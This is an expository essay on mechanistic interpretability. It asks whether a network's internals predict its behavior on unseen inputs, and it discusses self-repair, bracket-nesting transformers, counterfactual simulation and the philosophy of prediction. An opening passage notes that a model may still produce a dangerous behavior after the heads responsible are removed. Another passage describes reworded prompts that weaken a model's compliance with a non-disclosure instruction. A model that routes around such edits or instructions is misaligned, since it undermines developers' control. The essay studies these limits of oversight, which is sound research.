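Self-repair mainly makes predictions less reliable when someone has altered the network. A developer might delete the heads that produce a dangerous answer and predict that the model can no longer give it. Gong and colleagues warn that the model may still produce the behavior by another route. If nobody alters the model, backups usually make no difference to predictions about familiar inputs. For example, GPT-2 small will complete the sentence with "Mary" whichever heads produce the answer.

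McGrath and colleagues point out that a model never undergoes such ablations in ordinary use. An ablation may create a combination of activations that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda therefore suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of the ablation, as the LayerNorm effect seems to be.

However, an unusual input can act like an ablation if it leaves the main component inactive. In the earlier example, the system needs either A or B, and both may work on every tested input. If a new input disables only A, someone who thinks A is the whole mechanism will wrongly predict that the system fails. The actual failure rate depends on how often the same input disables both parts. If A and B each fail on 1% of new inputs, the system fails on one in 10,000 if those failures are independent and one in 100 if they always occur together. A perfect test record and the results of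 removing either part are consistent with both possibilities. A forecaster has to know what each part needs in order to work to tell which is true.

Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes move names in the unedited model too. They are backups only in the kind of sentence where researchers first studied them, so a forecaster who knew only about the main name movers could expect errors that the model doesn't make. But both groups of heads use information from the same earlier heads about which name occurs twice. If a sentence makes that information misleading, for example by mentioning Mary a second time, the backups probably can't prevent an error.

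Geneticists face a similar problem when they disable genes to learn what the genes do. Disabling one gene often has no visible effect because another does the same job, and disabling both may kill the organism. Yeast in a rich laboratory medium can survive the loss of most of its genes, one at a time, but many of the altered strains grow poorly when nutrients are scarce or the temperature changes. If disabling a gene does no harm, that shows only that the yeast can do without the gene in that environment. Similarly, an ablation that has no effect on the tested inputs may have an effect on others.

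The comparison is limited because an organism that loses a gene may gradually make more of another gene's product, while a network's weights stay fixed after an ablation unless someone retrains it. Those weights already determine how the network will respond. Researchers can therefore learn its response to a particular prompt by running the edited network, and need a theory of self-repair only to predict responses to prompts they haven't thought to try.

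## Forecasting behavior on untested inputs from a network's internals

To test directly whether looking inside a network helps, researchers can study it only on familiar inputs, forecast what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and then check. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with hundreds of small transformers trained on the same task. The networks got almost all the familiar inputs right, so their scores couldn't be used to tell them apart, but their behavior on new inputs varied greatly from one network to another.

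### Two rules that agree in training

Each network read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered "true" or "false". The researchers chose training strings on which two rules always give the same answer. Under the *counting rule*, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The *nesting rule* also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appeared |
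|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | True | True | Training |
| ((() | False | False | Training |
|)( | True | False | Only in the final test |

In the last string, the third bracket is a closing bracket with no open bracket to match. A network that counts brackets and a network that checks nesting give the same answers on the familiar kinds of strings, like the two adding programs.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers. They also varied the number of attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the *weight decay*, a training setting that pushes weights toward zero. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings like "())(". Sixty-six networks answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three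 layers, gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Many others were in between.

Eighteen one-layer networks followed a rule nobody had planned, answering "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

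### Attention patterns as a forecast

The networks gave their answers at a marker after the last bracket. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head attended from that marker to each earlier position. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. For example, "())(" has one violation, at its third bracket. A head counted as *hierarchical* if its attention clearly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

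Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. A *violation-detecting head* attends more to violations. A *sign-matching head* does so only if the last position in the string is a violation, and otherwise attends more to positions that are not violations. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

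The forecast was that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting answer more than half the time. But the forecast missed 32% of the networks that did so, because they had no detectable hierarchical head. A transformer can also check nesting without such a head, by spreading its attention evenly.

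Li and colleagues then compared several methods for identifying the nesting networks in a set held back for testing. The table gives the *AUROC*, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Basis of the forecast | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with new training settings |
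|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Forecasts based only on training settings, such as the number of layers, were the best when the researchers could draw on ordinary inductive evidence from earlier networks with the same settings. When the researchers held back every network with a particular depth and weight decay, these forecasts were little better than guessing, and forecasts based on attention were better.

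### Removing a head that predicts nesting

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads produced the nesting behavior by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This ablation hardly affected familiar strings, where accuracy fell by 0.6% on average. On new strings, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation, as expected if those heads produced the behavior, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it *more* often. The sign-matching heads interfered with nesting checks, even though their presence was a good predictor that a network would check nesting. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing attention patterns with their averages, gave the same result.

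This may be because sign-matching heads dilute the evidence that a new string is badly nested. All the new strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last position is never a violation, and a sign-matching head by definition attends to positions where nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues propose that such heads are either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a part that malfunctions on new strings.

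A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently attending to violations on new ones. This complicates the ablation result, because the researchers based their forecast on what heads did on familiar strings but sorted them for this comparison by what they did on new ones. When they sorted by behavior on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can predict a behavior while working against it, but not that most of the heads used in the forecast did so.

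The effects of ablation on familiar strings and on new strings correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

### The same forecast for English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers, of about 19 million parameters each, trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training data, these were always the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

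The researchers looked for heads that paid substantial attention to the main auxiliary just before the network began the question. Fifty-nine networks had one, and 76% of these usually moved the main auxiliary in new sentences. Of all the networks that did so, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that 45 of the 59 networks with such a head followed the main-clause rule, as did 8 of the 20 without one, for a total of 53 out of 79. Predicting the main-clause rule only for networks with such a head was therefore right for 57 networks, or 72%, compared with 67% for predicting it every time. Ablating these heads changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

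The forecast's success is a little surprising, because the main auxiliary in familiar sentences is also the first one, so a head that attends to it fits both rules. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with an imaginary translation model. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the sex, and only unfamiliar sentences can show which.

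### Predicting which answers will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which of a single language model's answers would be right, whereas Li and colleagues predicted how networks would differ from one another. The model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performed five tasks: giving the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. They then altered the prompts in ten ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy. Rewording the name task, for instance, lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%.

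Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows for the name task:

1. Start with an algorithm that earlier researchers have proposed and tested. Here its key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence.
2. Use interchange interventions, on familiar sentences that the model gets right, to find the combination of activations that stores this variable.
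3. Run the model on the altered sentence and save the stored value.
4. Insert that value into runs on several familiar sentences. If it stands for "first", the model should now give the first name in each of them, whatever it answered before.
5. Score the original answer by how often, or how confidently, the model does this.

If the altered wording has disrupted the usual calculation, the saved value will probably be weak or garbled and will have inconsistent effects in the other sentences. The forecaster doesn't need to know the right answer. But in the basic version of the method, the expected outputs come from the model's own answer, so a clear but wrong value could still score well.

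*Value probing* takes less computation because it needs no extra runs with inserted values. Researchers train a simple classifier to read the variable from the same activations, using familiar sentences that the model gets right. The score for an altered sentence is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. A 97% probability for "first" suggests that the model's answer is right, while 55% suggests that the calculation may have gone wrong.

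Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. The first was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. The second was a *probe*, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from activations, without regard to what those activations do. The table gives the AUROC for one alteration of each task. In each test, half the answers were right. For confidence, the table uses the best of the versions they tried.

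| Alteration | Model's confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices with another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, after examples only from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
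| Reworded Harry Potter questions | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent. On unaltered exam questions, neither method beat the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the known algorithm covers only how the model selects an option.

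Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in both its procedure and the activations it uses, so we can isolate the value of causal features by comparing the same kind of probe on different activations. Averaged over the six alterations of the price, name and city tasks, probes scored 0.81 on activations that store the algorithm's variables, 0.70 on activations at the end of the prompt, and 0.68 on background activations outside the proposed algorithm. In the other two tasks, the causal variables were at the end of the prompt, so the first two probes gave almost identical results. The causal features were clearly better where the comparison was possible, though the background features did better than guessing.

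Affecting the answer didn't necessarily make an activation a good predictor either. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it would be right. The model probably calculates these easily whether or not it makes a mistake later, much as a student can copy a problem correctly and still fail to solve it.

### Why the two results are compatible

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior. In the bracket study, heads that interfered with nesting predicted the model's behavior, but the two groups were predicting different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

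Training that teaches a network a rule can also leave a recognizable trace, which can help distinguish networks that learned the rule from networks that didn't. But a single trained model has the same weights for every question, so the presence of a feature such as a hierarchical head can't distinguish the questions it will answer correctly from those it won't. To predict that, a forecaster has to look at what the model computes on each question. Many activations may correlate with correctness on familiar questions, but those that help determine the answer are more likely to remain informative when the wording changes.

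Li and colleagues needed only familiar strings, so they could make a forecast before a network had seen any new ones. Huang and colleagues had to run the model on each altered question first. Users can apply their method to identify an existing answer as probably wrong, which is useful when nobody knows the right one, but developers can't use it to predict which alterations will cause errors before running the model.

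### Whether a forecast needs a true mechanism

Li and colleagues defend their approach with *instrumentalism*, the view that science aims to predict observations and needn't uncover the reality behind them. Realists, by contrast, think successful theories describe real things, such as quarks. An instrumentalist can use "this network represents nested structure" as part of a model that predicts a neural network's outputs, without insisting that a particular head applies the nesting rule. Li and colleagues point out that other sciences rely on correlations too. Geneticists have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers, and a doctor could use this link without supposing that hair color affects the drug.

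*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* argues, by contrast, that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish a mechanism that people can manipulate. For example, disabling the sign-matching heads to stop a network from checking nesting might make it check nesting more reliably. A forecaster can still use the heads to predict the behavior of the unaltered network.

A forecaster can predict behavior without knowing the true mechanism, as long as the link between trace and behavior holds in the new case. Knowing the mechanism can help someone judge when that link will break. For example, a climber who knows how a barometer works can recognize that a falling reading may be due to altitude rather than a coming storm. The hierarchical heads became less reliable for networks with new training settings, and a forecaster couldn't have worked out how much less from the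 heads alone.

The reasoning that led the researchers to these heads was not strictly necessary for predicting the answers. A classifier that used five general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, and no information about violations did slightly better. But it had to learn how those statistics related to the answers from 150 networks whose answers to new strings were already known. With the hierarchical heads, understanding the task at least suggests which answer to expect.

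### From brackets to larger models

The bracket study was unusually favorable to forecasters. The researchers knew the two main candidate rules, could build strings on which the rules gave different answers, and had hundreds of comparable networks, each with at most about 153,000 parameters. The developer of a large language model usually has only a few comparable models and no list of the rules it might have learned. Even in the bracket study, 18 networks followed a rule that no one had listed. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models. These experiments therefore can't show how often a trace will be available in a large model, or how anyone would recognize it.

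Some evidence suggests that traces work for larger networks when many are available. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that the software library PyTorch offers in an older and a newer version. They measured how varied each network's activations were for familiar images of the same kind, and predicted that the version with more variety would adapt better to new categories. Across 14 designs and nine sets of new images, the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher accuracy on familiar images was right only 37% of the time across all 20 designs. However, the method favored the older version in 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The pattern also didn't extend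 to blurred or otherwise corrupted images of familiar categories, for which ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

Attempts to extend causal prediction to larger language models have had mixed results. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted Huang and colleagues' methods to predict when two models would correctly judge whether a program works. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, they trained the methods on one programming language and tested them on another. Value probing beat the model's own confidence by 0.09 in AUROC and the best non-causal method by 0.04. No method stood out for the other model, gpt-oss-20b, and none transferred reliably between two collections of programming problems. Value probing had been the weaker method in the original study, and Campos and colleagues attribute its gain here to the activations it reads,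 not to inserting them into other runs.

In a broader test, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents were no better at predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior when, besides the original conversation, they could use a tool that describes the model's activations. This held for all three tools and both models tested. One edit renamed the inputs of a short function from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Gemma-3-27B misread the function in 26 of 30 attempts before the edit and in only one of 30 after it. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but those from one tool explicitly identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

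This result doesn't count against counterfactual simulation, because Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded tools that intervene on the model, which could have let an agent nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. In this test, training models on the results of earlier edits substantially improved their predictions about new ones, including edits to prompts from a different source, and helped more than a description of the model's activations did.

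Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues organized a competition to test such forecasts on mathematical reasoning (*AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, 2026). Entrants must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will still solve it after changes such as new numbers. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on its uncertainty while reasoning was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The organizers planned to include at least eight leading models and publish the final results in December 2026.

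## Explanations that predicted new behavior and explanations fitted afterward

Entrants in the olympiad competition must commit to their forecasts before seeing the results. Researchers who explain a network's behavior usually work in the opposite order, observing the behavior and then looking for a mechanism that fits it. Philosophers call this *accommodation*, which means building or adjusting a hypothesis to fit data already known. A *novel prediction* is a consequence of a hypothesis that nobody used to build the hypothesis. For almost two centuries, philosophers have disagreed about whether a hypothesis deserves more trust for predicting a fact than for accommodating it.

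### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to two Victorian philosophers. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them so much weight.

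Whewell's claim was too strong. Ptolemy's astronomy made successful new predictions even though it wrongly put the Earth at the center of the universe, and the astronomers who predicted Neptune's position relied partly on false assumptions. But many people have held the weaker view that a fact supports a theory more if scientists discovered it after proposing the theory. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens and Peirce among them.

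The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone. Keynes argued that if the hypothesis was only a guess, it gains no support from having been proposed before the data were seen.

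Scientists do care whether the prediction came before the data, though. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who already has some data and then publicly predicts them. Gardner, a philosopher quoted there, compares lying about the order to fabricating results. Keynes could agree that the lie is serious, because it suggests that the scientist had reasons for the hypothesis apart from the data.

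### A hundred coin tosses

Patrick Maher used a thought experiment to argue that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and guesses that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person much more about the last toss, although both make the same claim and the same 99 results support it.

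Maher's explanation is that the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Suppose only one person in a trillion has a reliable way to predict coin tosses. Someone who guesses gets 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. After 99 successes, a reliable method is therefore about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as luck. The person who copied down the results has given no evidence of such a method.

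Marc Lange changed the example so that heads and tails alternate perfectly. The advantage of prediction then almost disappears, because anyone who sees the first 99 results will expect the pattern to continue. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the parts of a hypothesis belong together, so that success with some is evidence for the rest. In the irregular sequence, nothing seems to connect the 100th toss to the first 99 unless someone predicted those 99.

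### Whether the fact was needed to build the hypothesis

John Worrall argues that it doesn't matter whether a fact was known before the hypothesis, only whether anyone needed the fact to build it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account, properly understood, is a less well formulated version of his own.

One of Worrall's examples is the wave theory of light, which doesn't by itself give the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can find it by shining the light through two narrow slits and measuring the distance between the bright bands on a screen:

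distance between bands = wavelength × distance to screen / distance between slits

Light passing through two slits 0.5 millimeters apart forms bright bands 1.18 millimeters apart on a screen a meter away. If light is a wave, these measurements give a wavelength of about 590 nanometers. They hardly test the wave theory, because a different spacing between the bands would just have given a different wavelength. But with the wavelength fixed, the theory predicts that the same light passing through a single slit 0.1 millimeters wide will produce a central band about 11.8 millimeters across on the same screen. Measuring that band does test the theory, because nothing is left to adjust.

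Worrall's view also allows old facts to count as strong evidence. Astronomers knew for centuries before Copernicus that planets sometimes seem to move backward across the sky. This apparent motion follows naturally from his idea that the Earth is one of several planets orbiting the sun, because the Earth periodically passes the others. Ptolemy's followers had to add extra circles to the planets' paths to get the same result.

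Deborah Mayo gives a counterexample to some philosophers' stronger claim that data used to build a hypothesis can never support it. When we calculate a class's average test score from the students' scores, the average is bound to fit them, but the scores are still excellent evidence that it is right, because a false average would not have fitted them.

### Prediction as protection against overfitting

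Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a more practical reason to value prediction. Data usually contain random errors, and a hypothesis with enough adjustable parts can fit both the real pattern and those errors. This *overfitting* makes its predictions about new data worse.

In their example, Penny builds a theory from some of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can't inspect the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. If we can inspect them, we may be able to compare them directly, using a score developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

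score = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose Penny's theory is a straight line with two parameters and a log probability of −30, and Annie's is a curve with eight parameters and a log probability of −27. Annie's theory fits better, but its score is −35, compared with −32 for Penny's, so we should expect Penny's to predict better. Knowing who saw which data adds no further evidence about which theory will predict better.

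### Trying twenty explanations

Searching through many hypotheses is another way to get a good fit by luck. Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. Several strong correlations turned up, but with so many comparisons, some would probably have appeared by chance.

Suppose a correct explanation of a network always fits a certain set of test results, while a wrong one has a 5% chance of fitting by luck. If researchers state one explanation in advance and it fits, the result favors the explanation being correct over it being wrong by 1/0.05, or 20 to 1.

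Now suppose they see the results first and try 20 explanations. If all 20 are wrong, and their chances of fitting are independent, the probability that at least one fits is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the researchers report only that their best explanation fits, the evidence favors one of the 20 being correct over all of them being wrong by just 1/0.64, or about 1.6 to 1.

Many Bayesians reply that timing in itself is irrelevant here, because they measure evidence by how probable it is under each hypothesis. Suppose the researchers publish all 20 results and only the seventh explanation fits. The probability of this outcome is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, if the seventh is correct, and 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 1.9%, if all are wrong. The ratio is 20 to 1, the same as for the explanation stated in advance.

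The seventh explanation may still be doubtful because it started with little support. To illustrate Keynes's point with numbers, suppose the researchers initially saw an even chance that one of the 20 explanations was correct, and had no favorite. Each then had a probability of 2.5%, compared with 50% for all 20 being wrong. The results raise the odds of the seventh against all 20 being wrong from 1 to 20 to even. If independent reasons had given a single explanation even odds at the start, the same results would raise its odds to 20 to 1.

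Readers rarely know how many explanations a team tried, and the team may not know either, because people often discard ideas without writing them down. A dated prediction is much easier to check. Researchers who have searched through many explanations can also test the one they kept on a new result. If the explanation fits, the new result favors it by 20 to 1, no matter how long the search was.

### Text that makes a model lose count

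In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made a prediction of this kind about how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a list of tokens, so it has to work out how many characters they contain, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, the lines were up to 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and period, so the model correctly predicted a line break.

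According to Gurnee and colleagues, several attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents this count as a position along a curve in its activations, and represents the line width similarly. Other heads, called *boundary heads*, rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Later parts of the model compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. When the researchers replaced the stored count with the average activations for a different count, this changed whether the model broke the line.

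The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend instead to "@@", a symbol that separates parts of the record and can be a sensible place to start counting. To test whether "@@" would disrupt the counting in ordinary prose, the researchers put it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, as the researchers had predicted, and the model no longer predicted a line break.

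Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same two places to see whether any odd pair would do this. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat, but a line break usually remained the model's most likely output. Only a few pairs had a large effect. If ten of the 180 had been that disruptive, a pair picked at random would have had a 1 in 18 chance of being one of them, so the prediction was quite risky. The pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to have larger effects on the answer, which supports the proposed mechanism.

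The fairest comparison is with someone who knows nothing about the heads but suspects that code symbols will confuse the model. This person might also have done well, since most of the disruptive pairs were related to code or separators. The researchers had already seen the heads attend to "@@" in code, so their new prediction was that this would happen in prose and change the model's answer. Li and colleagues cite the illusion as a case where researchers validated a causal explanation by proposing a specific failure, and note that interpretability researchers rarely predict outputs on unseen inputs.

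Gurnee and colleagues also correctly predicted something about the model's internals. After finding one boundary head, they predicted there must be others, because a single head could not produce a curved representation of the remaining space. One head they found gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the model distinguishes these cases by combining that head's output with those of other heads. This prediction was less risky, since heads with similar functions often occur in groups, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do.

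### Three explanations of networks that combine permutations

Researchers can find several explanations that fit even a small network. In one much-studied task, a network with just one hidden layer combines permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Given two permutations of five cards, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call this multiplication in a *group*. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

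Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, a square table of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. For inputs a and b, the network then gives each candidate answer c a score of

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, undoing it returns all five cards to their places. Apart from a simple code for odd and even permutations, the networks most often learned matrices for which the score is the number of cards returned to their places, minus one. This score is 4 for the correct answer and at most 2 for any other.

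Chughtai and colleagues supported this with ablations and with evidence from the network's outputs, weights and activations. Two kinds of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores. Removing the parts that were essential under their explanation made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing the rest did not hurt its performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort permutations into classes called *cosets*, such as all the permutations that put a particular card in a particular position. Suppose a neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5. It gives each position a different value (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). It takes the value of the position where the first permutation puts card 1, then subtracts the value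 of the position whose card the second permutation moves to position 5. The result is zero only if the two positions match, in which case card 1 ends up in position 5. The network can identify the answer by combining many such checks.

Stander and colleagues also tested their explanation with interventions. They wrote that it was very hard to do this research and be confident in the conclusions, even in such a simple setting. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with the dispute as an example of two apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same kind of model.

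In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but not how the neurons combine to produce the answer. In their own explanation, the matrices rearrange a small set of arrows, such as five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, and the network has neurons for every pair of arrows. Both the matrices and the cosets follow from this explanation.

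It also explains a result that surprised Chughtai and colleagues, who had expected networks to prefer smaller matrices. Networks learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common kind needs at least five arrows, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons. They already knew of this result, but didn't use it in the steps they describe for finding the mechanism. On Worrall's view, it therefore supports their explanation as a prediction would.

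### Testing the rival explanations

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that find the largest of four numbers. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five cards. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. Proofs based on Wu and colleagues' explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed no accuracy above zero for any network.

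The networks' accuracy was no surprise, so these proofs didn't predict a new fact. But an explanation that omits or misdescribes an important part of the calculation is unlikely to yield a good guarantee, so a high guarantee is strong evidence for the explanation. A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, because it may result from overly pessimistic assumptions in the proof, as Wu and colleagues admit may be true of their proof based on the coset explanation.

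The researchers examined the networks for which their own proofs had failed and found that many visibly departed from the explanation. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such departures. They identified the departures after seeing the failures, so the result for all 100 networks is the fairer measure of how widely the explanation applies.

To check whether Stander and colleagues' interventions could have exposed a wrong explanation, they also repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the numbers can't be divided into useful cosets, so the coset explanation must be false for these networks. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

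| Change to the network | Permutations | Addition up to 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the values for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' values | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Replace negative totals with positive ones instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The two kinds of networks responded to these interventions in nearly the same way. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results did little to support it, because networks that don't use cosets respond similarly.

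A network with random weights can serve as a similar control. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible method matched untrained language models to the name-completion algorithm with 100% accuracy. If an explanation gets the same score on a trained network and a random one, that score isn't evidence for the explanation, however high it is. Researchers therefore need to report their method's scores on networks that can't contain the proposed mechanism.

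### What makes a prediction a strong test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three conditions proposed by the philosopher Mario Alai for a fact to count strongly in favor of a theory. The fact should not have been needed to build the theory, should have been improbable beforehand, and should differ in kind from the facts used to build it. Improbability and difference come in degrees, so some predictions are better tests than others.

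A prediction is risky if it would probably fail if the explanation were false. GPT-2 small gives the right name in more than 99% of ordinary sentences like the one about Mary and John. If an explanation predicts that the model will get the next such sentence right, a correct answer favors the explanation by only about 1.01 to 1 over a forecast based on past behavior. One way to estimate the risk is to ask people who know the model's past behavior, but not the explanation, to predict the same result. If they usually succeed, the test is weak.

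It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a prediction was independent of the data used to fit the explanation, because researchers who know a result may adjust the explanation to match it without noticing. They can avoid this by setting some inputs aside at the start and writing down their predictions before running the network on them. If a prediction fails and they revise the explanation, they need new inputs to test it, because they used the old ones to make the revision.

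Inputs that researchers set aside for testing may still be very similar to the ones they used to develop an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* compares an explanation's success on new data to a model's score on a test set, which can come from the same source as the training data or a different one. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, tested their counterweight law only within the range of signal strengths they had already fitted. Gurnee and colleagues went further by moving from code to prose. A forecaster who wants to rely on an explanation for unfamiliar inputs needs tests of that kind.

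Failures far from the original data are harder to interpret. If "@@" had not affected the line break, the account of the counting heads might still have been right for ordinary text, because another part of the model could have corrected the count. Testing the explanation on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs helps show whether it is wrong in general or fails only outside ordinary text. If it fails only on the unfamiliar inputs, researchers can repeat their interventions on those inputs to see whether the heads have changed their behavior or something else has interfered.

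## How far an incomplete explanation of a large model can be trusted

Any explanation of a large network that a person can read leaves out most of what the network does. This needn't make it useless, since scientists often leave things out on purpose. The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant:

PV = nRT

The law treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract one another, although real molecules do both. Philosophers call a deliberate simplification like this an *idealization*. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C in a 24.6-liter tank, the law gives a pressure of one atmosphere, which is right to within about half a percent. If we squeeze the gas into half a liter, the law gives 49 atmospheres. Van der Waals's equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and their attraction, gives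 about 39:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

At about 66 atmospheres the gas starts to turn into a liquid. The ideal gas law can't predict this at any pressure, because it assumes that molecules don't attract one another, and without attraction they never form a liquid.

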